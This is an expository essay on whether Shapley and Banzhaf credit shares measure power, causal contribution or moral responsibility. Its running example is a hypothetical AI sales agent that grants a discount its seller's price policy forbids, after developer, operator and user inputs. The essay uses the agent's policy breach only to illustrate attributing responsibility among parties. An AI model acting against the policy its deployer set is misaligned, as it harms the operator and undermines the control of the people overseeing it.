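# Whether cooperative-game credit shares measure power, causal contribution or responsibility

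## Credit shares, causal models and a worked example

The Shapley value is a formula for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. A credit share is the part that such a formula assigns to one contributor. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in the early 1950s as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members might split the proceeds. Economists have used it to share out profits and costs, political scientists to compare the weight of voters in a council, and computer scientists to find out which inputs drove a machine-learning model's output.

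When the formula divides a profit, each share is money that someone can receive. The formula also yields a number for each contributor to an event, such as an accident, an election result or a bad decision by a computer system, even though there is nothing to hand over. People have long read that number as a measure of power, causal contribution, and moral or legal responsibility, and still do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases a framework for responsibility on the Shapley value, for settings in which several decision-makers interact. Demand for such numbers is growing with the use of AI agents, because harm from an agent typically involves several parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) treats dividing responsibility among those parties as a matter of breaking the harm into causal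 contributions and tracing each one to the party that bears it.

### Players, coalitions and the discount example

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players, who are the contributors, and a value function v. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set. For every coalition S, v gives a number v(S), which is the outcome, or the probability of the outcome, that S brings about.

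In this example, an AI sales agent, a language model that talks to customers and can set prices, grants a discount that the seller's price policy forbids. The developer trained the model and set its defaults. The operator deployed it and wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation. The user asked for the discount. The agent grants the discount only if the developer's default permits it (D) and either the operator's system prompt (O) or the user's instruction (U) asks for it. In the actual case, all three are present. The agent reads both requests before it answers, so neither takes effect before the other.

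Let v(S) be 1 if the discount goes through when the members of S make their contributions and nobody else does, and 0 if it does not. Game theorists call a coalition with the value 1 a winning coalition, even where, as here, nobody would call the outcome a win. There are three of them:

- {D, O}
- {D, U}
- {D, O, U}

The other five coalitions are worth 0. The developer's permission alone produces nothing, and two requests without the permission produce nothing either.

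Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined v(S) as the amount that a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. The discount example fits that definition because once D and O are in place, the user cannot stop the discount by keeping quiet. Shapley also set conditions, including that the players measure their gains on one scale and can pass them freely to one another, as they can with money. Players cannot pass forbidden discounts to one another, so this condition fails here, and a share cannot be read as a payment, which would be its most natural reading.

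A coalition's value need not be 0 or 1. In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) study groups of classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) that decide each case by a vote. In the two-category version, a coalition is worth 1 if its majority is right, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if its majority is wrong. Adding a member can lower a coalition's value in that game, so some shares are negative. A real language model's answers vary from run to run, so its v(S) would be the probability of the discount. The example uses only 0 and 1 so that the reader can check the sums by hand.

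### The Shapley value

Suppose the players join one at a time. The amount by which a player raises v on joining, possibly zero, is that player's marginal contribution in that order. A player's Shapley value is the average of their marginal contributions over all possible orders. Three players can join in six orders, and in each order exactly one player turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

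| Order of joining | Who completes the winning coalition |
|---|---|
| D, O, U | O |
| D, U, O | U |
| O, D, U | D |
| O, U, D | D |
| U, D, O | D |
| U, O, D | D |

The developer completes the winning coalition in four of the six orders, the operator in one and the user in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Listing orders soon becomes impractical (ten players have more than three and a half million of them), so the usual formula groups together all the orders in which the same players come before player i:

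φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i, since they can be arranged in |S|! ways before i and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The operator makes a nonzero marginal contribution only to {D}, which has weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. The developer does so to {O}, {U} and {O, U}, with weights 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3.

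Shapley's 1967 paper contains the same game as a market for gloves. Some traders own one left glove each and others one right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove for nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove has a value of 0.667 and each owner of a right glove has 0.167, or 1/6. The left glove corresponds to the developer's permission and the right gloves to the two requests. Under perfect competition the price of a right glove would be zero, because there is one too many. Shapley explained the 0.167 as some credit for the bargaining power that the more numerous side still has. This gives 1/6 a clear meaning, but only if the parties bargain, and the operator and the user of a sales agent do not bargain with the developer over a dollar.

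The formula also has a defence that does not mention bargaining or random orders. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the players achieved together, with nothing left over. In symbols, Σφᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: interchangeable players have equal shares. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
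- Null player: a player who never changes anything has a share of zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: if the values of two games v and w are added coalition by coalition, so are the shares. In symbols, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes the null player axiom as a requirement of fairness. Null players also occur in practice. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) give the example of Luxembourg, which had one weighted vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Community from 1958 to 1972. The other five members each had an even number of votes (two or four) and the threshold was twelve, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome.

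The axioms give the operator's share of 1/6 without any counting of orders. The derivation uses three simpler games: one in which D and O together suffice, one in which D and U together suffice, and one that needs all three. Adding the game that needs all three to the discount game gives every coalition the same value as adding the two pair games: 2 for the full coalition, 1 for {D, O} and {D, U}, and 0 for everything else. In each pair game, the player who isn't needed is a null player and gets 0, while the other two are interchangeable and get 1/2 each. In the game that needs all three, each player gets 1/3. By additivity, the operator's share in the discount game plus 1/3 equals 1/2 plus 0, so the operator's share is 1/6. The developer's share plus 1/3 equals 1/2 plus 1/2, so the developer's share is 2/3.

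The four axioms together imply 1/6, so anyone who doubts that figure has to doubt at least one of them. Additivity is the obvious one to question. It makes sense that someone who owns two businesses that pay out separately should receive the sum. But the derivation above uses a game in which the full coalition is worth 2. The arithmetic is sound, but a discount can't happen to degree 2, so it is hard to say what this step means for an event. Felsenthal and Machover raise a further difficulty for the value's original use as an estimate of what a player can expect from bargaining. The axioms justify that use only if no equally reasonable axiom conflicts with them.

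### The Banzhaf measure

The main rival drops the orders and uses coin tosses. A player is critical if withdrawing would change the outcome, given what the others do. Let every other player be in or out according to the toss of a fair coin. The Banzhaf measure of player i is the probability that i is critical:

βᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum again runs over all coalitions S without i, but now every coalition has the same weight. The formula applies to any value function, and its result can be read as a probability when v takes only the values 0 and 1 and adding a player never lowers v. Lionel Penrose and later John Banzhaf arrived at the idea independently while studying voting.

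In the discount example, for each player, the other two can be in or out in four ways. The developer is critical in the three where at least one request is present, so its Banzhaf measure is 3/4. The operator is critical only when the default permits the discount and the user does not ask, so its measure is 1/4. The user's is also 1/4. These add up to 5/4. The Banzhaf measure satisfies symmetry, null player and additivity but not efficiency, so its values are not shares of a fixed total. The normalised version divides each value by their sum, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

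The Banzhaf measure does not satisfy efficiency, but if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their two values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls this property 2-efficiency. Sarpe and colleagues prefer the Shapley value where the numbers must add up to the total, and the Banzhaf measure where the data are noisy or the game is large, because it is more robust and easier to estimate. This is sensible advice for pruning a set of classifiers, but it is less help in deciding whether the operator's number is 1/6, 1/4 or 1/5.

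The fair coin is itself a choice, and weighted Banzhaf values replace it with a coin that includes each other player with some probability p. The developer's value is then 1 − (1 − p)², the chance that at least one request is present, and the operator's is p(1 − p), the chance that the permission is present and the user's request is not. At p = 0.9 these values are 0.99 and 0.09. As p approaches 1, the developer's value approaches 1 and the operator's approaches 0. At that limit everyone else is certainly included, as everyone was in the actual case, so a party's value depends only on whether the discount would have failed if that party alone had held back.

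### Causal models and the but-for test

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Applying it requires knowing what would have happened without the factor, and a structural causal model is a way to write that knowledge down.

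The model consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side determines the left but not the reverse. Lightning can set the forest on fire, but a fire started some other way does not make lightning strike.

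An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had stayed at home, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0 and recompute FF.

For the sales agent, let E be 1 if the agent grants the discount. The equation is

E = min(D, max(O, U))

and in the actual case D, O and U are all 1, so E is 1. Set D to 0 and E falls to 0: the developer's default is a but-for cause. Set O to 0 and nothing changes, because the user still asks. Set U to 0 and nothing changes either, because the system prompt still asks. By the but-for test neither request caused the discount, although if both had been missing there would have been none. This is overdetermination, the presence of more causes than the outcome needed. Only the requests are in surplus here; the developer's permission has no substitute.

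Few people accept that result. Courts hold each of two culpable defendants liable when either act alone would have caused the harm. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing an outcome to depend on a cause under a contingency. Under the contingency that the user does not ask, the discount depends on the system prompt, so the system prompt counts as a cause. The user's instruction counts as one by the same argument. Halpern and Pearl had to restrict which contingencies are admissible to handle preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have produced the same outcome. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives, her throw is a cause of the shattering and his is not, even though the bottle would have broken without her throw.

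Under this definition, a party either is a cause or isn't. All three parties to the discount are causes, and the definition alone doesn't determine their shares of the credit.

What counts as a cause also depends on what the modeller includes in the equations. Halpern separates the variables that the equations explain from background variables, whose values the modeller takes as given, and only the former can be causes. Few people modelling a forest fire would list oxygen as a cause. Similarly, someone who took the model's defaults as a fixed feature of the technology would leave D out of the equations, and the developer would then not count as a cause. Halpern argues that no definition of cause can settle which model is right, and that an argument about causes ought to become an argument about models, where each side has to state its assumptions.

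The value function of the discount game follows directly from the causal model's equation for E. The value v(S) is what E equals when the variables of the members of S are set to 1 and the others to 0. Eight such interventions give all the values of v. A credit share is a weighted average over these hypothetical cases, whereas the but-for test compares the actual case with one alternative.

### Power, causal contribution and responsibility

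Power is what someone could bring about or prevent, whatever anyone actually did. The developer can prevent the discount alone, by forbidding it, but cannot bring it about alone. The operator cannot bring it about alone, because the request fails without permission, and cannot prevent it alone, because the user may still ask. The operator and user can prevent it together. Suppose the players withdraw one by one until the discount fails. The developer's withdrawal makes it fail in 2/3 of the possible orders, and the operator's and user's in 1/6 each. These are the same shares as before. Statements about power describe how one variable varies with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* calls this relation influence and reserves the word causation for the relation between things like droughts, famines and car crashes.

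Causal contribution is the part someone played in what happened. Suppose that on another day the user says nothing about price, and the agent grants the discount because of the system prompt. The game is the same as before, with the same eight values, so the user's Shapley value is still 1/6. But this user did nothing to produce the discount. To measure contributions to that day's event, an analyst must change the game, for example by leaving the user out, which gives the developer and the operator 1/2 each. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between forward-looking notions, which consider everything that might happen, and backward-looking ones, which start from an effect that has already occurred. It surveys uses of the Shapley value of both kinds, which apply the same formula to different games.

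Responsibility also depends on what people knew, what else they could have done, what they would have given up by doing it, and what the rules and customs of the situation required of them. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if he had no idea of the side effect, though a court might care more about what he should have known. They measure blame separately from responsibility to account for what the person knew. They say that neither measure accounts for intentions or alternative actions, which moral judgement seems to need. In their example, Truman was plainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly requires asking what else he could have done and what would have followed.

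In the discount case, the operator and user can differ in responsibility even though their shares are equal. Suppose the operator's system prompt contains a line left over from a promotion that ended last month, while the user has read the price policy and words the request to get around it. Most people would hold the user more responsible. If instead the operator wrote the line yesterday, knowing that the policy forbade it, and the user asked in good faith for the price a friend paid, most people would hold the operator more responsible. The value function is the same in both stories, and the symmetry axiom requires operator and user to have equal shares in each. Responsibility also depends on what it would have taken to prevent the discount, especially for the developer. A developer that could have blocked such discounts with a small change of settings is in a different position from one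 that could have done so only by making the model useless for sales.

A defender of the formula can reply that the game itself could account for knowledge, by counting a coalition only if its members knew that they could prevent the outcome. Baier and colleagues describe such a measure. The Shapley formula then divides responsibility as the analyst has already defined it through v, and the philosophical question is how to choose v.

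Baier and colleagues also concede that the particular value in a measure of responsibility may have no meaning of its own, although it can still rank events by their causal relevance. In this example, the developer comes first and the other two tie under the Shapley value, the Banzhaf measure and the but-for test, but the operator's number is 1/6, 1/4 and 0 respectively. Does 1/6 measure the operator's power over such discounts, its causal contribution to this one, its responsibility for it, or none of these?

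## The view that a credit share measures power

A political scientist would see the discount game as a voting rule in which one member holds a veto. Since the 1950s, scholars have used the Shapley value to measure how much power such a rule gives each member. On this reading, the operator's 1/6 measures the power that the rule gives the operator's position, regardless of what anyone did on a particular day.

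### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes is a bad measure of its power, though it is the obvious one. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a majority is 15. Any two of the three larger jurisdictions can win together, and the smallest can never turn a losing side into a winning one. The jurisdictions with 12 and 6 votes therefore have equal power, and the one with 2 has none. Milder distortions are common. In the European Council of Ministers of 1958, France had twice as many votes as Belgium but was critical less than twice as often, in 5/16 of cases to Belgium's 3/16 by Felsenthal and Machover's calculation.

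People who design legislatures need to know about such effects in advance. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. To expose such bias, they proposed measuring a member's power by the fraction of voting orders in which the member is pivotal, meaning that its vote first secures the bill. This index is the Shapley value of the voting game, so for the discount game it is again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Shapley and Shubik found that in a company with two equally large shareholders and many small ones, the small holders have more power per share than the large ones.

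Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, had measured power differently in 1946. He started with the probability r that the outcome matches a member's vote when everyone votes at random. Even a powerless member is on the winning side half the time by luck, so Penrose counted only the excess over one half, r − 1/2. He later doubled this to get 2r − 1.

The discount example has eight combinations of choices. The developer's choice matches the outcome in seven of them, all except the one where the default permits the discount and nobody asks for it, so the developer's r is 7/8 and its power is 3/4. The operator's choice and the user's choice each match the outcome in five, so each party has an r of 5/8 and a power of 1/4. These powers are the Banzhaf measures found earlier by counting critical cases. Penrose had noticed that the two calculations always agree. Banzhaf, an American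 lawyer, reached the measure in the 1960s while arguing that weighted voting could not deliver equal representation.

Felsenthal and Machover use a bet to give the Banzhaf measure a practical meaning. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a bill passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know the voting rule but nothing about the voters. The most you should pay to control one member's vote is that member's Banzhaf measure, in millions of pounds. With the same stakes on the discount, controlling the developer's default is worth £750,000, because it raises the chance of the discount from 3/8 to 3/4. Controlling the system prompt is worth £250,000, because it raises the chance only to 1/2.

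The case for reading a credit share as power is strongest when the power has not been used. A party has a veto even if it never needs to use it, so a measure of power has to consider cases that did not happen, and the value function lists all of them. Someone deciding who may write system prompts, or which defaults to lock, also has to compare the parties' control before there is any event to examine.

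### Influence and prizes

The trouble is that the operator has two numbers, 1/6 and 1/4. In *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), Felsenthal and Machover trace much of the confusion in this field to two different ideas of power, which they and the mathematician William Zwicker had distinguished in 1998. I-power is a voter's potential influence over whether proposals pass or fail. P-power is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winning side. They treat the Penrose and Banzhaf measure as a measure of I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of P-power.

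Their evidence for the second assignment is partly historical. The index came from a theory about dividing payoffs, and Shapley wrote of voting games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff". The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions involve no prize to divide. A legislature decides whether to act, and the act affects everyone, including those who voted against it. Felsenthal and Machover add that bargaining over a prize makes no sense when the ballot is secret, although voters surely have power then too. They also doubt that anyone can give P-power a fully coherent definition.

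Coleman's objection applies well to a forbidden discount. The user gets a lower price, the operator loses money, and the developer may lose a customer, but there is no prize for them to divide. If the Shapley-Shubik index could measure only P-power, anyone who reads a credit share as power would have to replace the index's 1/6 with 1/4.

Shapley and Shubik claimed that every scheme for measuring power other than theirs leads to logical inconsistency, which Felsenthal and Machover say is false. The proof behind the claim works for cooperative games in general but not for voting games alone, because it adds games together. Coalitions in a voting game are worth 0 or 1, but adding two voting games produces coalitions worth 2, as in the earlier derivation of 1/6. Pradeep Dubey gave a correct proof for voting games in 1975, though Felsenthal and Machover find one of its conditions far from compelling.

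### Straffin's two assumptions

The Shapley-Shubik index can also be derived without assuming a prize. Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, asked how likely a voter is to change the outcome under various assumptions about how the others vote.

Suppose each party to the discount makes its contribution with the same probability p. For any given p, their chances of being critical are the weighted Banzhaf values given earlier: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² for the developer, and p(1 − p) = p − p² for the operator and the user. Now suppose nobody knows p, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The averages are

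developer: ∫₀¹ (2p − p²) dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

operator and user: ∫₀¹ (p − p²) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

which are the Shapley values. If the parties act independently with probability one half, the same two expressions give 3/4 and 1/4, the Banzhaf measures.

Averaging over p gives the same result as averaging over random orders. If each party arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely, and when one party arrives at moment p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p.

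The calculation also shows why these shares add up to 1. For a given p, the discount goes through with probability 2p² − p³. The three probabilities of being critical add up to 4p − 3p², which is the slope of that curve. The curve rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so its average slope, and therefore the sum of the shares, is 1. Efficiency follows here from giving every value of p equal weight, so it need not be assumed as a principle of fair division.

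So 1/6 and 1/4 are both probabilities that the operator is critical, and they differ only because they come from different assumptions about how the parties' choices are correlated. Under independent coin tosses, all three parties contribute or all three hold back a quarter of the time. Under the common unknown p, they do so half the time. The second assumption would suit an observer who doesn't know which trade the parties are in, if some trades tolerate off-policy discounts and others don't, and developers, operators and users all follow the custom of their trade.

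Straffin's derivation of the Shapley-Shubik index assumes a lot about voters of whom we claim to know nothing. Leech's *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* shows that the index needs stronger conditions than the Banzhaf measure. Felsenthal and Machover accept that Straffin's derivation makes the index a measure of influence, but they deny that the result is truly a priori, because it treats voters as "identical clones". The objection has force, although the Banzhaf measure also makes an assumption about behaviour, since it treats voters as if they tossed fair coins, and few voters do that.

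### Vetoes

We can also choose between the measures by testing them on cases where most people agree about what a measure of power should show. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) propose five such tests for blockers, players with a veto. The developer is a blocker because every winning coalition contains it.

| Postulate | Banzhaf measure | Shapley-Shubik index |
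|---|---|---|
| Strong subadditivity: a bloc that includes a blocker has no more power than its members had separately | fails | fails |
| Weak subadditivity: the same, for blocs made up only of blockers | fails | passes |
| Strong minimum power: a blocker has at least 1/k of a dictator's power if some winning coalition has k members | fails | passes |
| Weak minimum power: the same, if all k members are blockers | fails | passes |
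| Added blocker: a new player with a veto leaves the ratios between the other players' power unchanged | passes | fails |

A game in which all three parties must consent shows most of the Banzhaf measure's failures. Each party is critical only when the other two agree, so each has a power of 1/4. That is less than a third of a dictator's power, although the three together can dictate the outcome. If they merge, their total power rises from 3/4 to 1.

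Abizadeh and Vetta's counterexample for the Shapley-Shubik index has the same structure as the discount game. Suppose the developer and the operator merge, as happens when a company deploys its own model. The merged company can both permit the discount and ask for it, so it no longer needs the user. Its power is 1, while the developer and the operator had a total of 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 when separate. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that a partner should add little to a bloc that already has a veto, since the bloc can block without help. But the merger also lets the developer produce a discount without another party, which it couldn't do before, and it is not obvious that a sensible measure must ignore this.

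The added-blocker test is harder to dismiss. If a fourth party, such as a hosting company with a filter, also has a veto over the discount, the developer's Shapley-Shubik index is 5/12 and the operator's is 1/12. By this index, the developer's power rises from four to five times the operator's, although the new veto constrains both in the same way. By the Banzhaf measure, the ratio stays at three to one.

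A newer measure, the Recursive Measure, passes all five tests. It gives partial credit to voters who are on the winning side without being critical. Abizadeh and Vetta devised both the measure and these versions of the tests, so passing them is weaker evidence than it looks. Scholars also disagree about which tests are fair. Felsenthal and Machover proposed that a blocker's share of total power should never fall below 1/k, a condition the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies. Abizadeh and Vetta reply that this condition concerns a vote's value to someone who wants to buy it, and they take the fact that the index satisfies it as a sign that the index measures expected payoff.

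### Rules and behaviour

Critics of the whole approach say that these indices reflect the voting rules but not how people behave. Gelman and colleagues pursued this criticism by testing the coin-tossing model against election results. If voters decided by tossing coins, large elections would almost always be close, and the percentage margin would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. A state with a hundred times as many voters would have margins a tenth as wide. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting curve fell as n to the power −0.16, compared with the model's −0.5, so a hundredfold increase in voters cut the margin by only about half. Margins also depended only weakly on size in elections to the US Congress, American state legislatures and European national parliaments.

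This is because voters' choices are correlated. Recessions and scandals shift opinion across a whole country. To check this, Gelman and colleagues removed the national swing from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random into artificial states. In the shuffled data the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing implies.

The error in the coin-tossing model affects how voting systems are judged and designed. Using the model, Penrose recommended giving each nation in a world assembly votes proportional to the square root of its electorate, and Banzhaf concluded that the US Electoral College favours voters in large states. Gelman and colleagues find that weights proportional to population are roughly fair, and that the square-root rule would give people in large jurisdictions too little voting power.

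Defenders answer that a constitution should ignore behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover define a priori power as the influence a voter has "by virtue of the rule", and few people would argue that Utah should receive extra electoral votes because it reliably votes Republican. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that every combination of choices should count because each member has the right to choose either way. Parties to an AI agent's actions can change their habits too, and an operator who has never misused a system prompt has the same control over it as one who misuses it daily.

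Gelman and colleagues accept that a measure may ignore the voting patterns of a particular election, but they argue that treating all voters alike does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Many models treat voters alike and still allow their votes to be correlated. This seems right, and it limits what the constitutional defence can achieve. The rule of the discount game determines who has a veto and which parties are interchangeable. Deriving 1/4 or 1/6 also requires an assumption about how often each combination of the other parties' choices occurs, which the rule does not provide. Felsenthal and Machover themselves called for a unified approach to a priori and actual power in *Myths and meanings of voting power* (2001).

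### The Pirate Party's delegated votes

A test with individual votes comes from Germany's Pirate Party, which let its members vote on proposals through an online platform called LiquidFeedback. Members could vote themselves or delegate their vote to someone else, who could pass it on. Those who delegated could take their vote back at any time. Some members collected so many delegations that others feared for the party's democracy. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the complete record from August 2010 to November 2013, with 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

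They compared theoretical, potential and exercised power. Theoretical power was the Shapley or Banzhaf figure calculated from the voting weights in each ballot. A voter had potential power in a ballot if their weight was large enough to decide it, given how everyone else had voted. A voter exercised power if the result would have been different without their votes.

The super-voters had a great deal of potential power but used it sparingly. The average ratio of exercised to potential power was 0.34, and 84.9 percent of results would have been the same without any delegations. Kling and colleagues still chose to predict potential power, because this restraint might not last. Their choice fits the view that a credit share measures power, since on that view a person who could overturn a decision but doesn't is still powerful.

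Both standard indices underestimated potential power, but the Shapley value came closer, with a squared error of 0.903 against 1.320 for the Banzhaf measure. Its perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts individual cases, was 78.6 against 297.9. Straffin's result explains the gap. Members tended to agree about a given proposal, which fits the Shapley value's assumption of a common p better than the Banzhaf measure's assumption of independent coin tosses. The Shapley value therefore predicted influence better than the Banzhaf measure, which was designed for influence, even though Felsenthal and Machover assign the Shapley value to prize-sharing.

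Members also tended to approve proposals, with an average approval rate of about 0.71. Kling and colleagues therefore kept the common p but replaced the uniform distribution with one fitted to the members' approval rates, which cut the squared error to 0.627 and the perplexity to 76.6. Some improvement was to be expected, because they fitted and tested the distribution on the same platform's records. The comparison between the Shapley and Banzhaf figures avoids this problem, since neither has anything to fit. When they added the approval bias but kept the voters independent, the squared error rose to 2.220, which suggests that the coin-tossing model mainly lacked agreement among voters.

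A corrected measure that predicts influence better may no longer give shares that add up to 1. With the Pirates' fitted distribution, the developer in the discount example would have a power of about 0.88, and the operator and user about 0.16 each. These add up to 1.21 rather than 1, because a total of exactly 1 depended on the uniform distribution.

### When one party influences another

People can also act alike because one follows the other, so a change in the leader's choice also changes the follower's. Beisbart and Bovens (2009) built a measure of power for this case in *How to make a difference*. It is the probability that the outcome would have been different if the voter had voted differently, with the other votes allowed to change in response.

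In an example from Beisbart and Bovens, A, B and C decide by simple majority. A is an opinion leader for B, who votes the same way as A 90 percent of the time. C votes independently, and each of the three is equally likely to vote yes or no. If the other votes stay fixed, A is critical only when B and C disagree, which happens half the time. But if A had voted the other way, B would usually have done the same, and their two votes would have formed a majority, so Beisbart and Bovens calculate A's power as 0.9.

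The method uses a probabilistic causal network, a causal model with arrows from each vote to the votes it influences and probabilities for the background conditions. The first step is to find which background conditions are compatible with what is known about the actual votes. The next is to intervene on A's vote, cutting any arrows that lead into it, and recompute the votes downstream of it and the outcome. If A influences B, changing B's vote does not change A's. When a voter influences no one else, the result is the probability that the voter is critical, even if the votes are correlated through a common cause. If the votes are independent fair coin tosses, this probability is the Banzhaf measure.

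The same thing can happen with a sales agent. Suppose the operator's system prompt makes the agent open every conversation by mentioning special prices, and users ask for the discount only when they see this. The developer's permission and the operator's prompt are each present with probability 1/2. If the user's behaviour is held fixed, the operator is critical a quarter of the time. If the user's response to the prompt is included, the discount depends on the operator whenever the developer permits it, so the operator's power is 1/2. The eight values of v are the same as before, because v sets each party's contribution separately and so removes the influence of one on another. Neither standard index can measure this kind of power unless the analyst changes the game.

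Beisbart and Bovens also apply their measure to a single occasion. If we know how everyone voted and how the votes depend on one another, no probabilities remain, and a voter's power on that occasion is 1 or 0. On the day of the original discount, when all three parties contributed and none influenced another, the developer's power was 1 and the operator's and user's were 0, which matches the result of the but-for test.

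## The view that a share measures causal contribution to one event

The operator asked for the discount in its system prompt, and the agent read the prompt and granted the discount. A measure that gives the operator 0 for that day only because the user also asked misses the operator's causal contribution to it. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) tried to measure how much a person contributed causally to an event that has already happened.

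Braham and van Hees wanted such a measure because law and ethics often tie punishment and reward to how much someone contributed. Everyday speech has phrases for this, such as "the main cause", and the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had thought the idea valid but unavoidably vague. Braham and van Hees compare this position to saying that Smith is taller than Jones while admitting that one has no idea how to tell. Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees, and *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) lists Braham and van Hees among those who think it does.

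### The NESS test

Three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Any two of them could lift it, but all three help. By the but-for test, none of them caused the rescue, because if any one of them hadn't helped, the other two would still have lifted the trunk.

The NESS test gives the answer most people expect. The name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In its weak form, an event c is a cause of an outcome if there is a set of events, including c, such that:

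- every event in the set occurred;
- together they were sufficient for the outcome;
- without c, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient.

Any two of the walkers form such a set, so all three were causes. A child picking up twigs nearby was not a cause, because removing the child from a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, use a poisoning example to show why every event in the set must have occurred. Ms Borgia poisons Giovanni's mushrooms and his wine. Either is enough to kill him, and he takes both, so eating the mushrooms and drinking the wine are both causes of his death. If she forgets to poison the wine, drinking it is not a cause, because the poisoning that would have made it deadly never occurred.

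The strong form requires every member of the set to be necessary, not only c. Legal theorists usually prefer it because it excludes unnecessary members. In the discount example, {D, O, U} is a sufficient set in which the developer is critical and neither request is. Only the weak form accepts this set as evidence that the developer was a cause. The developer still passes the strong test because it also belongs to {D, O}. Felsenthal and Machover point out that, for votes at least, the two forms always agree about who was a cause. Their results differ only when someone counts the sets.

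Preemption is a problem for both forms. If an analyst records only that either throw was enough to break the bottle, Billy's late throw passes the test along with Suzy's. Braham and van Hees knew the test had difficulties and referred readers to Halpern and Pearl's causal models for a fuller treatment. They also built the test into a formal theory of moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes that theory as the most influential of its kind but rejects its definition of causation.

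### Counting sufficient sets

The NESS test gives only a yes-or-no result. Suppose a committee's five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The first two vote for it, the others vote against, and it passes with 55. It would have failed if either supporter had voted against it. Braham and van Hees conclude that the member with 35 votes contributed no more on this occasion than the member with 20. They call this kind of contribution specific. It has no size, unlike a person's overall contribution, which is the number of sufficient sets in which that person's action was critical.

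| Sufficient set in the discount example | Critical members |
|---|---|
| {D, O} | developer, operator |
| {D, U} | developer, user |
| {D, O, U} | developer |

The counts are 3, 1 and 1. Braham and van Hees want shares that add up to 1, so they divide each count by the total, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

A simpler explanation of the developer's larger share is that the permission was necessary and neither request was. Braham and van Hees answer with a case of four actions, in which the event occurs if action a is combined with any one of the others, or if the other three are combined without a. No action is necessary, yet a seems to contribute the most. It is critical in six sets and each of the others is critical in two, so a's share is 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6.

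They argue for using the weak form of the test with an example of another committee. Five members choose between x and y, and x wins if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for x. The strong form counts only sets without idle members, and there are five: member 1 alone, and the four possible trios of the others. Member 1 belongs to one of these sets and each other member to three, so member 1, who could have carried x alone, gets a share of 1/13, while each of the others, who could not, gets 3/13.

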